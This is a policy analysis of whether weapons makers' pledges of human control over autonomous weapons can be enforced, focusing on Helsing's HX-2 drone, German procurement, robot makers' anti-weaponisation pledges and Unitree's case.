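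A military can measure how well its reviewers catch errors. Airports test their security staff by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags and counting how many the staff notice. Commanders could likewise add known errors to the queue of recommended targets, with a safeguard to remove any that a reviewer approved. They would then know what share of errors their officers catch, and whether that share falls when the queue gets longer.

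## Does a firm's promise of human control bind it, and how can it be checked?

Outsiders can read a manufacturer's promise that a person stays in control, but they would probably never see how many errors an armed force's officers catch, even if the force measured it. A firm can rewrite its product page whenever it likes, so the promise binds the firm only if someone outside it can check whether the promise has been kept and enforce it.

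### Who could enforce a promise?

| Route | Who can enforce it | What an outsider can see | Known case about human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement contract | The buyer, and the parliament that approves the money | Price and some conditions, rarely the technical terms | Anthropic and OpenAI, with the Pentagon |
| Weapon review | The state that wants to use the weapon | Usually nothing | None made public |
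| Export licence | The exporting government | Sometimes the destination and value | None known |
| Investor conditions | Shareholders and lenders | Published investment policies, but not private terms | None known |
| Consumer or securities law | Regulators, and misled buyers or shareholders | Court filings, if anyone sues | None known |
| Reputation | Customers, staff, journalists and campaigners | The promise, and sometimes footage of the product in use | The robot maker Unitree |

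A contract is the most direct way to bind a firm to its promise, because the buyer can refuse delivery or stop paying. According to UNODA, SIPRI invited delegates in Geneva to a March 2026 briefing that presented procurement as the phase in which states specify how people and machines will interact. But a contract covers only the promises the buyer asked for, and if the buyer later wants less human control, the two sides can change the terms. Anthropic lost a customer after trying to bind that customer by contract.

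A parliament can attach conditions when it approves a weapons purchase. In February 2026 the Bundestag's budget committee approved first orders, worth about €540 million, for attack drones from Helsing, a Munich company that makes military AI software and drones, and its Berlin rival Stark. Kurier's *Deutsche Bundeswehr bekommt "Kamikaze-Drohnen"* lists the committee's conditions. The defence ministry must prove that the drones have completed qualification and are ready for series production before it requests the planned deliveries. It needs the committee's consent to go beyond the first order, and must report on progress after six months. The committee also capped purchases at €1 billion per firm. None of the reported conditions covers the operator's role, although the unpublished contracts may.

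In the same debate, opposition parties objected to the American investor Peter Thiel's stake in Stark. The defence minister, Boris Pistorius, replied that the contractor had assured the ministry in writing that Thiel had no access to operational matters, according to taz's *Stark und Helsing erhalten Zuschlag*. Members of parliament could press for a similar written assurance about when a drone may attack without an operator's confirmation.

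The group Article 36 pointed out in its 2017 paper that weapon reviews exist to apply the law as it stands. Reviewers therefore have no duty to check a promise that goes further than the law, such as that a person will confirm every target. The group also argued that a weapon needs a new review when its software or configuration changes, for example when an armed drone that a person used to direct starts taking its targets from a separate computer system. Such changes could be frequent. Helsing advertises software updates over the air, so the drone that soldiers use in the spring may behave differently from the one that lawyers assessed in the winter.

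An exporting government could license a weapon only in a version that needs an operator's confirmation. It would struggle to check that condition after delivery, especially if a software setting could remove it. Investors could attach similar terms to their money. Stop Killer Robots held an event with investors during the September 2026 talks in Geneva, but that shows interest in the subject, not binding terms.

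Consumer law mainly protects people who buy things for their own use, not armies. Securities law is more promising, because it generally forbids false statements that matter to investors. But a shareholder would still have to prove the statement false, which is difficult if the firm promises a human role in all "critical decisions" and also decides which decisions are critical.

### What became of the robot makers' pledges

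In August 2014, Clearpath Robotics, a Canadian company with 56 employees, pledged not to make "weaponized robots that remove humans from the loop" and supported an international ban. Campaigners believed it was the first pledge of its kind. Stop Killer Robots' *Company pledges it won't develop killer robots* (2014) reproduces the company's letter, which said it would keep supplying autonomous systems to military clients, especially for logistics, reconnaissance, and search and rescue. Its clients already included the Canadian and American defence departments, so the pledge could have cost it business. Clearpath defined a killer robot as one for which no human makes the final decision to take a potentially lethal action, so software that ranks targets for a soldier to approve would not break the pledge.

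Clearpath also joined a much larger pledge in 2018. According to the World Economic Forum's *These tech leaders have signed a pledge against killer robots* (2018), 150 companies and more than 2,400 individuals promised to "neither participate in nor support" the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons. The company count seems to include other organisations, since the article names University College London and the Swedish AI Society among the signatories. Google DeepMind also signed, and its parent company has since dropped a separate promise not to build AI for weapons.

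In October 2022 Boston Dynamics and five other robot makers promised not to put weapons on their general-purpose robots or help others to do so. The promise appears in Boston Dynamics' *An Open Letter to the Robotics Industry and our Communities*, and Axios' *Boston Dynamics pledges not to weaponize its robots* (2022) names the other five firms as Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath, Open Robotics and Unitree Robotics. It applies even if a person controls the robot, so it doesn't depend on a definition of human control. It is also much easier to check than a promise about operators, because a camera can record a rifle on a robot's back.

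The letter leaves room for exceptions, however. The firms would review customers' intended uses only "when possible", and said they did not object to existing technologies that governments use to defend themselves. Boston Dynamics' chief executive, Robert Playter, told Axios the concern was about individuals who had improvised weapons on commercial robots.

Unitree, a Chinese company that sells robot dogs for less than $3,000, has become the main test of the letter. In May 2024 state television showed Unitree's robots in a joint exercise with Cambodia, where a soldier said they could replace people in reconnaissance and "target strikes". A Chinese military video from April 2025 shows a Unitree dog firing an automatic rifle. That July, a vocational college armed one of the dogs with a rifle and another with a rocket launcher. Kharon, the research firm that reported these examples, also found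 that at least eight of Unitree's university customers held licences for classified defence research or manufacturing. One of them, North University of China, said in documents from December 2022, two months after the letter, that it had bought Unitree's products for "weapon science and technology".

None of this proves that Unitree armed a robot or knew that a customer would. The company has said that it doesn't sell to the Chinese military, and it is unclear how the military acquired the robots. When Russian media showed one of the company's robot dogs with a rocket launcher, Unitree blamed resellers and said it couldn't trace the robot, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese robotic dog maker Unitree distances itself from Russian report*. American marines have also tested a Unitree robot with a rocket launcher. But a review of customers' plans should find a purchase for weapon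 science, so either Unitree's review was weak or the company thought one was impossible.

Concern for its reputation can hold a firm to a pledge only if the firm depends on people who object to the breach. The publicity seems to have done Unitree little harm at home. Two months after the rifle video, a funding round with several state-affiliated backers valued the company at about $1.7 billion, though American legislators called for restrictions on it. Chinese rules introduced in March 2025 limit what anyone may publish about the military, so Unitree might be unable to explain what happened even if it wanted to.

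### Eight questions for a manufacturer

Article 36 wrote its 2017 questions for government reviewers, who can inspect a weapon and its test results. It suggested asking, for example, which civilian objects or people might fall within a target profile, and whether a commander can change the weapon's settings after activating it. Reviewers have to read the answers together, since a weapon with a broad target profile needs tighter limits on area and time. An outsider can put similar questions to a firm, and should look for a number or a document in reply.

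Helsing's HX-2 is a good test case because both the company and its critics have said a lot about it. Helsing's product page, *HX-2*, describes a 12 kg electric drone with a range of up to 100 km that destroys itself when it strikes tanks, artillery or other military targets. UAS Vision's *Update on Helsing HX-2 Current Development Status* reports how the company's co-chief executive, Niklas Köhler, explained the attack to journalists. He said the drone receives the coordinates and description of a target that reconnaissance has already found, such as a battle tank in position. After the operator gives the launch command, the drone flies to the area and searches for the target itself. Once the operator confirms that it has found the right one, the drone attacks on its own.

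Fakti.bg's *German drones for Ukraine*, which relays a Deutsche Welle report from the front near Pokrovsk, similarly describes the last step, in which the pilot confirms a target the AI has identified and the drone then flies to it.

In the table, "documented" means a buyer or an independent reporter supports the answer, "claimed" means only the company supports it, and "unknown" means no public answer has been found.

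| Question | Public answer for the HX-2 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Which functions are automated? | Navigation, search, target recognition and the final approach | Claimed; documented in part for the approach to a confirmed target |
| Who sets the target profile? | A target report sent to the drone describes the target | Claimed; who writes the description and what the software accepts as a match are unknown |
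| What limits area and time? | A range of up to 100 km | Claimed; any limits on the search are unknown |
| What happens when the link is lost? | The drone can still search for and engage targets | Claimed; whether it needs earlier confirmation is unknown |
| How long does an abort take? | No figure | Unknown |
| How many approvals does one person handle an hour? | No figure, though one operator can control a swarm | Unknown |
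| What is logged? | No answer | Unknown |
| How was the system tested? | The German armed forces carried out live-fire trials | Documented; the hit rate is undisclosed |

Helsing describes the operator's role inconsistently. Its product page puts a person "in or on the loop for all critical decisions", while UAS Vision reports that the company sees the operator as "on the loop". *Helsing’s HX 2 simulator at Enforce Tac* (Barone, 2026) reports that company representatives emphasised "human in the loop" control at the Enforce Tac 2026 trade fair. The launch announcement (Helsing, 2024) promised "full human control and oversight". In the sequence Köhler described, the operator is in the loop, because the drone waits for a person to confirm the target.

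The difference between the labels matters most when the drone loses its link to the operator. The product page advertises the drone's ability to "search for, re-identify and engage targets even without a signal". Janes took this to mean that the drone could still find and attack targets without the link. But an operator can't confirm a target over a broken link. The drone might attack only targets that the operator had confirmed before the link failed, which would resemble the terminal guidance on many Ukrainian drones. Or it might attack anything that matches a target description, with the launch order counting as the operator's approval. The word "re-identify" fits the first, safer design, but "search for" leaves the second possible. Calibre Defence's *HX-2 strike drone in test with France, Germany and the UK* confirms only that the drone can keep tracking a target through the final phase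 after the link fails.

The HX-2's range also affects what the operator knows. Its top speed, reached in the final approach, is 220 km/h, so a 100 km flight takes at least 27 minutes. By then, the tank in the original report may have left and a civilian vehicle may have parked nearby. The operator's confirmation is the main protection against a strike based on outdated information, if the video is good enough to show such changes.

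The operator may be unable to abort an attack in its final moments, as with most weapons. Köhler said the last three seconds determine whether the drone hits, and at top speed it covers about 180 metres in that time. European Security & Defence writes that the operator decides on the drone's actions throughout, which implies that the operator can abort while the link works. A useful answer would specify the last moment when an order to stop still works.

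Helsing's plans could increase operators' workload. Its other co-chief executive, Gundbert Scherf, wants "less operators and more drones" in missions that combine reconnaissance and strikes, according to Janes, and the company and a partner expect to make such missions ten times faster. If an operator now took an hour over a mission with one confirmation, the faster version would require one every six minutes. That may be plenty of time to examine one tank, but an operator controlling ten drones would have an average of only 36 seconds for each confirmation.

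### What the tests measured

The HX-2 and Stark's Virtus passed live-fire trials in the week of 9 November 2026. *German attack drones pass live-fire tests, with first deliveries planned this year* (Höller, 2026) reports that the trials covered the approach to a designated target and the effect of the warhead. Germany's procurement office did not disclose how many shots it fired or how many hit, and neither drone has completed qualification. The trials provide some evidence that the drones strike what a person has selected, but they do not establish how often the software would propose the wrong vehicle to the operator.

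Earlier reports from Ukraine are less favourable, and Helsing disputes them. Only 25% of the HX-2s could launch in frontline tests by one Ukrainian regiment, according to a German defence ministry presentation from November 2025 seen by Bloomberg. The drones also lacked the AI components for guidance and visual target acquisition, according to Kyiv Post's report on the presentation. The ministry said its leadership had not reviewed or approved the document, according to UNN's *Ukraine postpones new Helsing drone orders due to testing issues*, and Helsing called it unverified in a statement to The Defense Post. If the presentation was right, those drones depended on their operators far more than the advertised version does. Three people told Bloomberg that interference near the front had cut contact between Helsing's drones and their operators, so the question about a lost link is a practical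 one.

A Ukrainian document recorded five hits in 14 attacks by Helsing's drone, according to Militarnyi's *WELT*, which relays a report from the newspaper Welt. The document listed unstable video and limited target acquisition among the causes. Helsing replied that so few flights could not support a conclusion. It claimed hit rates close to 100% in tests in Germany, Britain and Kenya, according to Yeni Akit's *Türkiye'den TB2 SİHA almaları gündeme gelmişti!* Helsing is right that the sample is small. If the attacks were independent, five hits in 14 would be compatible with a true hit rate anywhere from about 13% to 65%. But a drone with a hit rate close to 100% in those conditions would almost never hit only five times in 14. Most likely, the conditions or the versions of the drone differed.

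MOPO's *„Wichtiger Schritt“* reports that the German armed forces will receive a different version from Ukraine's, so the Ukrainian results and experience of how the operator confirms a target may not apply to the German version. An outsider who asks the eight questions should therefore ask which version each answer describes.

Hit rates are also weak evidence about human control. A drone could hit every target its operator confirmed and still misidentify many civilian lorries as tanks. The operator might reject all of these proposed targets, or might fail to catch a few of the errors when the video broke up. Testing this would require civilian vehicles on the range and a record of what the software proposed and what the operator approved. No such results are public for the HX-2.

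### Why do firms use this language?

One explanation is that a norm is taking hold, and engineers and managers now regard human control as an obligation. Helsing says it has held to its principle since it was founded, and that staff can challenge decisions on ethics and on which countries it should sell to. According to Barone, the company also stresses that operators need to understand the limits of AI, and has built a training tool for them. Training costs money, so it is better evidence of commitment than a slogan. Refusing a sale or a feature that a lawful customer wanted, as Anthropic did with autonomous warfare, would be stronger evidence, because the firm's words would then be hard to explain as marketing. No such refusal by Helsing is publicly known.

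The language may instead reassure the public while practice stays the same. Evidence for this would include firms using the same phrases as they automate more of an attack, and giving no figures when asked. The HX-2 partly fits this explanation because its maker promises full human control but also aims for fewer operators per drone. When the drone appeared in 2024, critics were already complaining that AI had long since undermined human agency in such weapons, according to heise online's *Swarm formation*. But firms could also be leaving questions unanswered because of ordinary military secrecy. A firm can't publish how its drone behaves under jamming without helping the enemy jam it. It could show that secrecy was the real reason by letting a parliamentary committee or an independent laboratory examine the answers in confidence.

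Firms may also be repeating what their customers require. Calibre Defence reports that Helsing could technically let the AI decide whether to attack, but leaves the decision to people because of its own commitment and because Western armed forces demand a human in the loop. BAE Systems' use of the British government's term "context-appropriate" is also consistent with this explanation. If it is right, firms' wording should differ between customers and change soon after those customers' policies do.

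Germany may soon provide a test. *Autonome Waffen* (Eckert, 2026) reports that the government considers the use of weapons without human action possible in principle and has pressed internationally for more latitude. If the armed forces asked for an HX-2 that could attack without confirmation, Helsing's commitment would conflict with its customer's demand. If Helsing refused, that would support the explanation that a norm has taken hold. If it agreed and dropped the promise, customer demand would better explain the earlier wording. If it delivered the feature but kept the wording, that would suggest the wording serves to reassure, although Helsing could easily defend that choice because "on the loop" is a loose term.

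Customer demand is the explanation that best fits the public evidence on the HX-2, mainly because the company's known restriction matches its buyers' requirements. A norm may still play a part, since armed forces may require a human in the loop partly because campaigners spent a decade arguing for it. A norm that works through procurement can restrain a firm whose managers don't share it, but only for as long as buyers keep demanding a human in the loop.

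### Does the concept help to legitimise the weapons?

Critics fear that the language of meaningful human control lets arms makers present the weapons it was meant to restrain as acceptable. Demanding such control implies that a weapon with enough of it is legitimate, but nobody has settled how much is enough. A manufacturer can then appear responsible, without lying, by contrasting its drone with a machine that kills without any human control, which hardly anyone defends. Clearpath's 2014 letter shows how close opposing some autonomous machines can be to marketing others, since it condemned killer robots and also offered armed forces other autonomous systems.

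Campaigners reply that they never meant the phrase to certify a weapon as acceptable. Article 36 wanted states to have a new legal duty to prohibit the use of systems without the necessary control, and stated that weapon reviews alone would not be enough. It also left open the possibility that some technologies might never allow sufficient control, however well an army organised their use. The Campaign's proposed ban on weapons that target people would apply even to a weapon under perfect control. A firm that adopts the phrase has therefore accepted only the part of the proposal that suits it.

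This is a fair account of what the campaigners intended, but the criticism concerns the effect of their language, which is difficult to establish. According to Höller, German lawmakers used to be sceptical of armed drones, but the budget committee has now approved thousands. If talk of human control had won them over, we would expect to see signs of it in the debate, but the objections reported in February concerned Thiel's stake and whether the drones worked. Perhaps the promise of an operator had already settled the ethical question for most members, or perhaps the threat from Russia mattered more and few of them thought much about the operator.

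The legal question came up again in November 2026, when the Bundestag's research service saw considerable problems under international law in using AI-assisted kamikaze drones, according to *Bundestags-Gutachten sieht Bedenken bei Bundeswehr-Kamikazedrohnen* (2026). The committee can still act, because the ministry needs its consent for any order beyond the first. It could require answers on lost links, aborts and logging before it releases more money, and write those answers into the contract.
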